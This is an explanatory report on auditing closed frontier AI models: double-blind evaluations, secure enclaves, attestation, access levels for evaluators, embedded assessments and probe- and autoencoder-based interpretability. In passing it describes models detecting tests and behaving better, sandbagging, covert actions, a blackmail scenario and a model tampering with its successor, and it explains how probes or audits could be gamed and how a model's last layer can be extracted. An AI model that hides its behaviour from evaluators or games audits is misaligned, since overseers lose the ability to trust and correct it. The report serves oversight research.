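In August 2026, Google tried an arrangement in which outside evaluators tested a closed model without seeing its weights, and Google couldn't see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that collected each side's approvals. AVERI, an auditing institute, and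 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the tests with unpublished prompts. The tests were benchmarks of the model's text output and involved no artifacts.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested the part that Google left out. It ran *vLLM-Lens*, a library for probes and steering, in an enclave with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, provided the enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026), they put the overhead at 33% to 38%.

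That range compares the same slow setup inside and outside an enclave. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations needed for each token once and replays them with a single instruction to the GPU. The library can't copy out activations during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the processor has to send each operation separately over an encrypted link. In the post's detailed timings, apparently from another model, ordinary generation without an enclave took 0.445 seconds, while generation with the library in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of the slowdown comes from losing replay, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the lost speed by turning replay off only for the layers the auditor reads.

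Google's pilot tested a closed model without exposing its activations, while Pour Demain's test used activations from an open model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give auditors access to a closed model's activations, with controls on what leaves the enclave. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but somebody still has to build and test the interface. Legal agreements and code review may take longer than the engineering. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which describes the Gemini deployment, identifies them as the main bottleneck.

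### What the developer could give away

Even next-token probabilities can reveal part of a model. The last step in a language model multiplies its final activation, a list of d numbers, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting list may have 100,000 scores, but it is always a combination of the matrix's d columns. Someone who collects more than d of these lists can find d, the model's width, by counting how many are independent. The lists also determine the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 to steal the last layer of a production model through its public interface. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites the attack as a reason for developers to restrict access to probabilities.

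An auditor with activations could recover more of the model. From the final activations and the scores they produce, the auditor could solve for the last matrix using ordinary algebra and little more than d examples, where d is the model's width. Activations from before and after a sublayer are the data needed to train a copy of it, as is done for transcoders. Activations from a single middle layer reveal much less, mainly the model's width and how it arranges different texts relative to one another.

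There seems to be less evidence about using activations to steal a model in practice. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for model theft, but their category includes access to the weights. They also acknowledge some of the threats they list are hypothetical.

A developer can hide the model's width by multiplying each activation by a fixed random matrix that shortens it. Goyal and colleagues used this method to keep their probes small, rather than to hide the width, when they trained lie detectors on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They cut each averaged activation to 256 numbers, and the detectors still reached an AUROC of 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. But an existing dictionary wouldn't work on the shortened activations.

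Returning only scores is safer still. A thousand scores of 4 bytes each take up 4 kilobytes. Even if a dishonest auditor hid stolen weights in every bit, copying a 16-gigabyte model would take four million such audits.

### What the auditor could give away

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for deeper access protect the developer but not the auditor. A developer that runs the interface can record every prompt. Some developers offer not to keep any data, but outsiders can't easily verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private one.

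Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger of a developer gaming an audit to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, where cars recognized the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and then ran cleaner. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Letting the developer obtain a probe could also be worse than letting it obtain a set of test questions. An auditor can write new questions, but a developer with the probe and its labelled examples has most of what it needs to train a model to pass.

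A developer will want to read any program that touches its weights, but the auditor can keep its probe and prompts secret if they are separate from the program. The developer reads a short program that loads a probe and a list of prompts, and the auditor encrypts the actual probe and prompts. *Auditor in a box* describes a scheme in which both parties sign a plan, the enclave runs only that plan, and neither party can change it alone.

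The auditor may still learn something about the model. In a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-2 stood in for a secret model, and the evaluators could see its architecture. *Double Blind Evals* lists hiding the architecture among its next steps.

### Proving which model ran

An enclave can also produce evidence of what it ran, through a process called remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it as follows:

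1. The enclave starts from software that both sides have inspected, and creates a public key for encrypting files and a private one for decrypting them.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software. It signs the fingerprint and the public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of the software they inspected, and upload their encrypted files.
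4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the audit.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the weights, program and test data to the result. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

This proves that a particular set of weights produced the result, but the developer could still serve different weights to its customers. To prevent that, Schnabl and colleagues run the public service in an enclave too. The enclave loads only weights whose fingerprint matches the log, and it signs every reply. A developer that serves customers from ordinary machines can only assert that the weights are the same, or let the auditor compare the served model's behavior with the audited model's.

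The cost depends heavily on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which is actually the ratio for the run without an enclave. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and on a modern GPU it adds about 7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls enclaves impractical for large models. The GLM-5.1 test seems to contradict this, although models too big for one machine will need enclaves that span several.

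With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip maker and the people who run the verification service instead of the developer. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but *Double Blind Evals* notes that outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because they depend on private signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers. A false result would then go undetected only if it appeared on every maker's hardware, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights.

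Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this reliance on hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then supplies with each result a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But creating the proofs takes a lot of computation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own. For now, that makes it poorly suited to running thousands of prompts through a large model.

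Rechecking part of the work takes less computation. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), a developer evaluates a model on many generated inputs and claims a result, such as a 60% pass rate, and the auditor repeats a few of the evaluations. Catching an error of size g takes a number of repeats proportional to 1/g, while estimating the rate from scratch generally takes a number proportional to 1/g². Ignoring constants, an error of one percentage point requires 100 repeats instead of 10,000. The auditor still needs some way to run the same model.

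Activations can help show that a developer ran a different model from the one it claims. In *DiFR* (2025), the developer sends short summaries of the model's activations, and someone with a trusted copy of the model reruns the text and compares the results. For two models of 8 billion weights, one to four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. With a closed model, a regulator or an enclave would have to hold the trusted copy.

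*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could write any text and compute matching summaries afterwards. This matters less when a probe reads fixed prompts from the auditor, because the correct activations don't depend on who wrote the text. But a developer could still use the right model for the audit and a different one for its customers.

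### When the model changes after the audit

A developer could fine-tune its model the day after an audit. The signed result would still be true of the old weights, but they would no longer be in use. Even a small update can multiply a probe's false alarms. A new identifier for every version would show that the model had changed, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the identifier can be arbitrary, so that it reveals nothing else about the model.

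Auditors can also watch for changes the developer doesn't announce. *KBF* (2026) lists three tools that compare a public interface with its past behavior. B3IT uses inputs whose answers are likely to change if the model changes slightly. Log Probability Tracking follows the probabilities of the first token in a reply, and the Stability Monitor measures how much the replies change in meaning.

These tools can't tell whether a change matters to a probe. They would also miss a rotation of the residual stream, since the model's text stays the same. To catch that, somebody has to rerun the probe on its test inputs. With an enclave, the two sides could agree in advance to do this for every new set of weights.

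### A worked example: a deception probe on a closed model

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a closed model, Kestrel, lies about work it has done for a user. The auditor has no activations from Kestrel and wants to keep the test prompts secret, so the auditor and Kestrel's developer use an enclave.

The auditor first needs labelled lies. It can ask Kestrel whether simple statements are true, keep the statements Kestrel judges correctly, and then instruct it to deceive. A wrong answer about one of those statements counts as a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on lies of this kind, and the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. The auditor therefore tests the detector on a different kind of lie, kept out of the training set, in which Kestrel denies knowing something it answered correctly in a neutral conversation.

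| File | Supplied by | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed plan, with the program and a compatibility manifest | Both | Both |
| Kestrel's weights, tokenizer and chat template | Developer | Developer |
| Training set: prompts for 3,000 true and false answers | Auditor | Auditor |
| Calibration set: tasks that yield 2,000 honest work reports | Auditor | Auditor |
| Test set: prompts for 500 denials and 500 honest replies | Auditor | Auditor |
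| Audit set: 10,000 tasks with reports that no program can check | Auditor | Auditor |
| Kestrel's replies, each with a score rounded to two decimals | Enclave | Auditor |
| Total counts and the signed statement | Enclave | Everyone |

The calibration tasks have outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passed its tests. The enclave keeps only the reports that match the outcome.

1. **Fix the model.** The developer publishes the fingerprint and version identifier of the Kestrel it is serving to customers. Both sides sign the plan, which names the hook point and lists everything that may leave the enclave.
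2. **Check the enclave.** Each side verifies the chip's signature and the software's fingerprint before uploading anything. The enclave stops if the weights don't match the published fingerprint.
3. **Check the setup.** The program runs the test inputs from the manifest and stops if the token counts or activation lengths don't match the developer's published values.
4. **Train the probe.** The program fits a linear probe to the training answers, and a second one to the same answers with their labels shuffled. The second probe should have an AUROC near 0.5 on the test set. If it does much better, the program has a bug.
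5. **Set the threshold.** The program scores the 2,000 honest reports and chooses the threshold that 20 of them reach, which is a false-positive rate of 1%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.
6. **Test on the other kind of lie.** The program measures how many of the 500 denials reach the threshold. The plan sets a minimum in advance, say 30%. If the probe catches fewer, the audit stops and the published result is that the probe failed.
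7. **Run the audit.** Kestrel carries out the 10,000 tasks and writes its reports, and the probe scores them. Suppose it flags 260. Honest reports alone would produce roughly 60 to 140 flags, so the auditor reads the flagged reports to see whether they contain lies or just a style of report that the calibration set lacked.
8. **Compare with the public service.** The auditor sends 200 prompts that needn't stay secret to both the enclave and the public interface, and compares the probabilities of the first token. A clear difference suggests that customers are getting another model or different settings.

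Without an enclave, the developer could run the same program itself. It would then see every prompt, and the auditor would have to take its word for steps 2 to 7. The auditor could repeat some prompts in a different order and check that their scores match, but a developer determined to cheat could pass that test.

When the developer releases a new version, the two sides repeat the audit from step 1 with the same files to get a new probe and threshold. The auditor should also replace any prompts used in step 8, since the developer has now seen them.

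## What access auditors have now and what the rules require

The Kestrel audit could go ahead only because the developer agreed to it. Real developers have mostly limited outside evaluators to sending prompts and reading replies, which isn't enough to run a probe, a dictionary or a steering vector. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting evaluators to work inside their companies. These evaluators will see far more than outsiders used to, but it is often unclear whether they will see activations.

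### Why outputs alone are not enough

In 2024, Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, evaluators usually studied only a model's inputs and outputs. Casper's co-authors at Apollo Research explained that looking inside a model can also help an evaluator understand why it behaves as it does, which gives more confidence in a claim that the model is safe.

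The access scale by Charnock and colleagues, which Casper also worked on, repeats the main technical objections. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on how well the evaluator draws out what the model can do. Tests of outputs have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on.

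Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and an evaluator who tested a million a day would need about 340,000 years to test them all. An evaluator with gradients can instead measure which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer and use that to guide the search, though this can also fail.

Evaluation awareness has since made the problem worse. Apollo Research lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation about being tested. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will produce the same good behavior.

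### How deep the access goes

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues define three access levels. Each combines access to the model with information about it and time to work. This is the part that concerns the model:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Artifacts that can run | How the paper classes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, versions without safety training, a way to switch off safety filters | None | Best practice |
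| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | None | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | All | Beyond the state of the art |

AL1 already gives auditors more access than the public gets. AL2 would let an auditor fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but not run a 50-kilobyte probe on it, because AL2 doesn't include access to activations. Charnock and colleagues leave activations out of AL2 even though they class a limited view of activations as grey-box access and AL2 is meant to be the grey-box level.

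Companies had already given outsiders parts of AL2. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test several versions of their safety filters and see the filters' scores. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer all of AL2 today. They call AL3 experimental because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information, so some private arrangement may have gone further.

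Evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release also had only about a week. That is enough to fit a probe to labelled prompts, but hardly enough to train a large dictionary, explain its directions and check the explanations. An auditor on that schedule would need ready-made artifacts. A longer audit has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime. A threshold set on the early version could then be wrong for the released version.

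### How much the audit can assure

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole.
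- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At the top of the scale, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. A developer could send an auditor activations for every prompt, which goes beyond AL2, and the auditor might still have only the developer's word that the activations came from the right model.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when one of them fails. This suits artifacts well, because a finding that rests on a probe may not hold for the next version of the model. The idea seems right, though many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that carry out evaluations, including Apollo Research and AVERI, and so have an interest in seeing more audits.

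### What Apollo Research and AVERI propose

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI proposed a minimum level of access for outside evaluators that goes well beyond AL2. Evaluators would be able to fine-tune the model and would get its raw written reasoning, its activations, versions with weaker safeguards, and the relevant tools.

They argue that training can teach a model to stop expressing a goal while still representing it internally. They expect activations to be harder to disguise through training than outputs. That is plausible unless someone trains the model against the probe itself, which a developer with the probe could do.

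Under the proposal, auditors would get activations by default whenever there is reasonable suspicion that a model recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms on them, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. In practice this would cover nearly every audit, because the same document's guidance for evaluators is to assume that evaluation awareness is always present.

A company would have to provide a steerable endpoint if its own staff use steering vectors to make a model less aware of being tested. The more general rule, already described, is that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own.

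A drawback of parity is that outsiders' access depends on how the company tests its own models. A company that never steers its models during testing would not have to give outsiders a steerable endpoint. It could even reduce its obligations by doing less interpretability work in its own safety tests. The fixed minimum limits this problem, because the company would have to provide activations either way.

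Some of the proposed access doesn't involve activations. For example, Apollo and OpenAI had to edit o3's written reasoning partway through their test, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow. When they inserted thoughts about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

### Why developers hold back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety: "Some of it could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Its examples of commercially sensitive information are computing power and training. Anthropic uses these reasons for not telling the public to explain why it is letting evaluators in. They don't justify keeping activations from people who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

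Charnock and colleagues describe the risks of giving evaluators this access. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a model's safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safety training to help plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access, often just before a release, when the people who could do it are busy.

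They rate white-box access as the most dangerous kind because it makes model theft easier. But they think companies can manage most of these risks with precautions other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where outsiders read documents under supervision.

The strongest objection to a rule giving evaluators activations by default may be the cost. A developer would have to build and maintain a secure interface for every model, including those where the activations teach evaluators nothing beyond what the written reasoning already showed. Anyone who proposes such a rule should be able to say which evaluations would use the activations and how.

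### What the EU Code of Practice says about activations

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as loss of human control. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models spells out how companies that sign it should do this.

According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.4 of the Code defines adequate access for in-house evaluators as including the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and raw scores for possible next tokens. So a company's own evaluators should be able to use separately released interpretability tools when an evaluation calls for them.

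It is harder to say whether outside evaluators can rely on the same list. Charnock and colleagues apply other parts of Appendix 3.4 to them, including the provision that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations and the one on sharing past results. If the part about activations also applied to outside evaluators, an auditor who uses a probe would have a good argument for getting activations. But Charnock and colleagues treat activations as an extra that companies may offer under Appendix 3.2, to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities.

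The Code's general standard for outside evaluators is "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. This vagueness led Charnock and colleagues to write their scale. They warn that following best practice or the state of the art doesn't necessarily satisfy the Code. They read the Code as requiring companies to give outside evaluators at least AL1 access, which can't support any artifact.

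The Code is more specific about monitoring after a model's release. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. This helps people who test outputs, but probes read a model's internal activations, which a transcript doesn't contain.

Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that the EU issue guidelines to settle what counts as state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5. They presumably want the guidelines to include activations.

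### American laws and a voluntary standard

Apollo Research names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules whose aims would suffer if evaluators can't overcome evaluation awareness. But its American example of how governments could require deeper access is federal purchasing. Under two sections of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, officials could write access requirements into the evaluation standards for AI systems that the government buys for high-stakes uses. Developers who want those contracts would then have a reason to comply, but others could still refuse.

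The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for evaluators called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For an evaluation that runs a probe, sufficient access almost certainly means at least access to the model's activations. An evaluator can cite the standard in negotiations, or decline the job if the developer refuses access, but the standard doesn't oblige developers to grant it.

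### Evaluators move into the companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint trial with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

In September, leaders of several companies promised to give outside evaluators more access, similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. They had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor's training. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September,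 recommends that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

Artifacts should be easier to use on site, because the evaluator works at a company computer. Activations never have to leave the building, so theft is less of a worry. But an embedded evaluator may also have to follow a model through training, which means reading many checkpoints (copies saved at different stages). Each checkpoint is in effect an updated host model, so a probe from an early checkpoint needs its threshold checked again on later ones.

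Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the evaluators' findings.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

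It is unclear whether the six people from METR can read activations. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, compares their use of internal tools and systems to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic's researchers used probes and steering when they tested Mythos Preview, but the risk assessment team may not have these tools if interpretability is another team's job.

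METR's work at Anthropic has produced two very different reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated October 20, came from the older kind of arrangement. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for the second report and published less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that it had left material out and whether its findings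 depended on that material.

An audit with artifacts could easily run into the same trouble. To let others check a probe's result, the auditor would want to publish the hook point, the width and the number of layers, but the developer might say these details are useful to competitors. If they were withheld, readers would see a detection rate but couldn't tell whether the probe had read the right place.

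### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

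One of the assessors, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turned down. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

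Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

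Here is what the evaluators at both companies are due to receive, according to these announcements and reports:

| Evaluator and host | Access described | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with the company's risk assessment team | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, tools and computing power for its own tests | Unclear |
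| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw written reasoning, transcripts, selected internal evaluations, some use of its own tools | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Use of Goodfire's own platform on "model internals" | Almost certainly |

OpenAI says that assessors may also receive source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Source code normally reveals a model's width and how its layers are arranged, so a company that shares it has little reason to withhold activations to keep those details secret. It might still withhold them for other reasons, such as the work of setting up the tools.

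METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn things at Anthropic that would interest OpenAI. This is one of the worries about outside evaluators. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

Google's known steps are the joint trial with METR and the double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which covered only the model's text.

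### An outsider's own tools on a closed model

Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the closest of these to an outsider running its own artifacts on a closed model. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI and use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs. The terms don't specify whether this will involve probes, dictionaries or the neuron descriptions Goodfire has recently favored. They also don't specify whether Goodfire will bring finished artifacts or train new ones on site. Training new ones seems more likely, because nobody outside OpenAI has had the activations needed to fit a dictionary to its closed models.

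It is also doubtful that this is an audit. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company isn't an ideal judge of a client that has tried to buy it, even if it said no. Transluce, by comparison, is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and temporary workspace.

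The project could still matter for European rules. Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the state of the art partly because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. If Goodfire counts as an outside evaluator, that reason no longer holds, and companies that signed the Code will find it harder to argue that activations are too experimental to share. They could reply that Goodfire is a contractor with a narrow task, and that nobody has yet shown the same access working for an auditor who reports to the public.

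## How much an artifact's output proves in an audit

Even with the right activations and an artifact that fits the model, an auditor needs more than the artifact's output to establish a finding. How much a high score from a deception probe proves, for example, depends partly on how common lies are. Suppose the probe catches 57% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, and one answer in a thousand is a lie. Out of a million answers, it flags 570 lies and 9,990 honest answers, so only about 5% of the flagged answers are lies. To report that the model lied, the auditor needs more evidence about the individual answers, and readers of the report need a way to check that the evidence supports the claim.

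### Reports that cite internal evidence

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how a language model uses such evidence when it writes an audit report. Each of the 60 cases was a passage from a law or policy about AI. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify the important issues in the passage and cite evidence for each finding. Yoo ran every case once with each of ten kinds of evidence, keeping the passage and instructions fixed, which produced 600 reports.

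Yoo gave the auditor four kinds of evidence. The first was notes and sentences taken from the passage. The second was readings from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage, including labels of active directions from Google's public dictionaries and the effects of steering. The third combined the two. The fourth was a control, in which the auditor received internal readings from a different passage without being told. Reviewers scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5, using reference answers they had written beforehand.

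| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal readings raised the number of citations from 3.87 to 10.13 per report, but the reports became less well grounded. When the readings came from the wrong passage, reports had almost as many citations, 9.65 on average. Reviewers gave 39 of those 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these reports, the auditor had understood the passage but supported its findings with irrelevant readings. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak, so a reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would probably have accepted most of them.

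The auditor strongly preferred evidence with readable labels. It cited 93% of the dictionary entries it received but only 3% of the steering results. It cited 96% of the entries even when they came from the wrong passage. Labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" fit almost any law about AI, which probably made them easy to misuse.

This experiment can't show how useful internal evidence is in a model audit. The passage already contained the answers, so Gemma's activations could add little, whereas an auditor investigating a model's honesty has no such text. Both models were also small. A stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatch, and Yoo didn't test whether people would. The combined evidence was slightly more useful than the passage alone, but it contained about 23 items instead of three, so the improvement may have come more from the number of items than from mixing kinds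 of evidence.

The control would work in other audits. An auditor could write the report again with readings from unrelated inputs and compare the two versions. If the conclusions stay the same, the readings weren't supporting them.

### Explanations in words

Dictionary labels are short and often vague. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an artifact that writes several sentences about each activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

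1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces an activation h'.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖h − h'‖² small.

Researchers hope that if the reconstructor can recover the activation h from a text, the text describes what h contains. But the training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs at Anthropic, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalized it for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

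An NLA is much harder to release separately than a probe or a dictionary. Its verbalizer is a full-sized language model made from the host model's weights, so publishing one for a closed model would give away something very close to the model itself. Anthropic has published NLAs only for open models. Outside auditors of Claude would have to borrow Anthropic's NLA and trust that it was the one the company uses.

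NLAs are also slow. Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The NLA's contribution is convincing here because it led to evidence that people could check without using the NLA.

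In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces the influence of dictionary directions, supported this conclusion. An auditor who only searched the explanations for "deception" could have reported that Opus planned to lie.

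In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the team also looked for signs that Opus recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. This happened on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

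Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to awareness.

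The percentages are harder to interpret. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 22% of responses would count as aware. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests such mistakes are rare in them, but they could be more common on exam questions, which look like tests whether or not the model thinks of them that way. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model had expressed openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than treating them as estimates of what the model believes.

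### When an explanation is wrong

The NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Mistakes like this are common, but an auditor can catch them by reading the original text. The explanations were right more often about general themes than about names or quotations. They were also right more often about points that recurred at several nearby tokens. An auditor can reasonably give more weight to themes and recurring points in statements about the model's reasoning too, but nobody has tested this because there is no original text to compare those statements with.

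In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "French speaker" when the activation represented a Russian speaker, and the reconstructor learned to map "French speaker" back to that activation. Reconstruction would be excellent even though every explanation was false.

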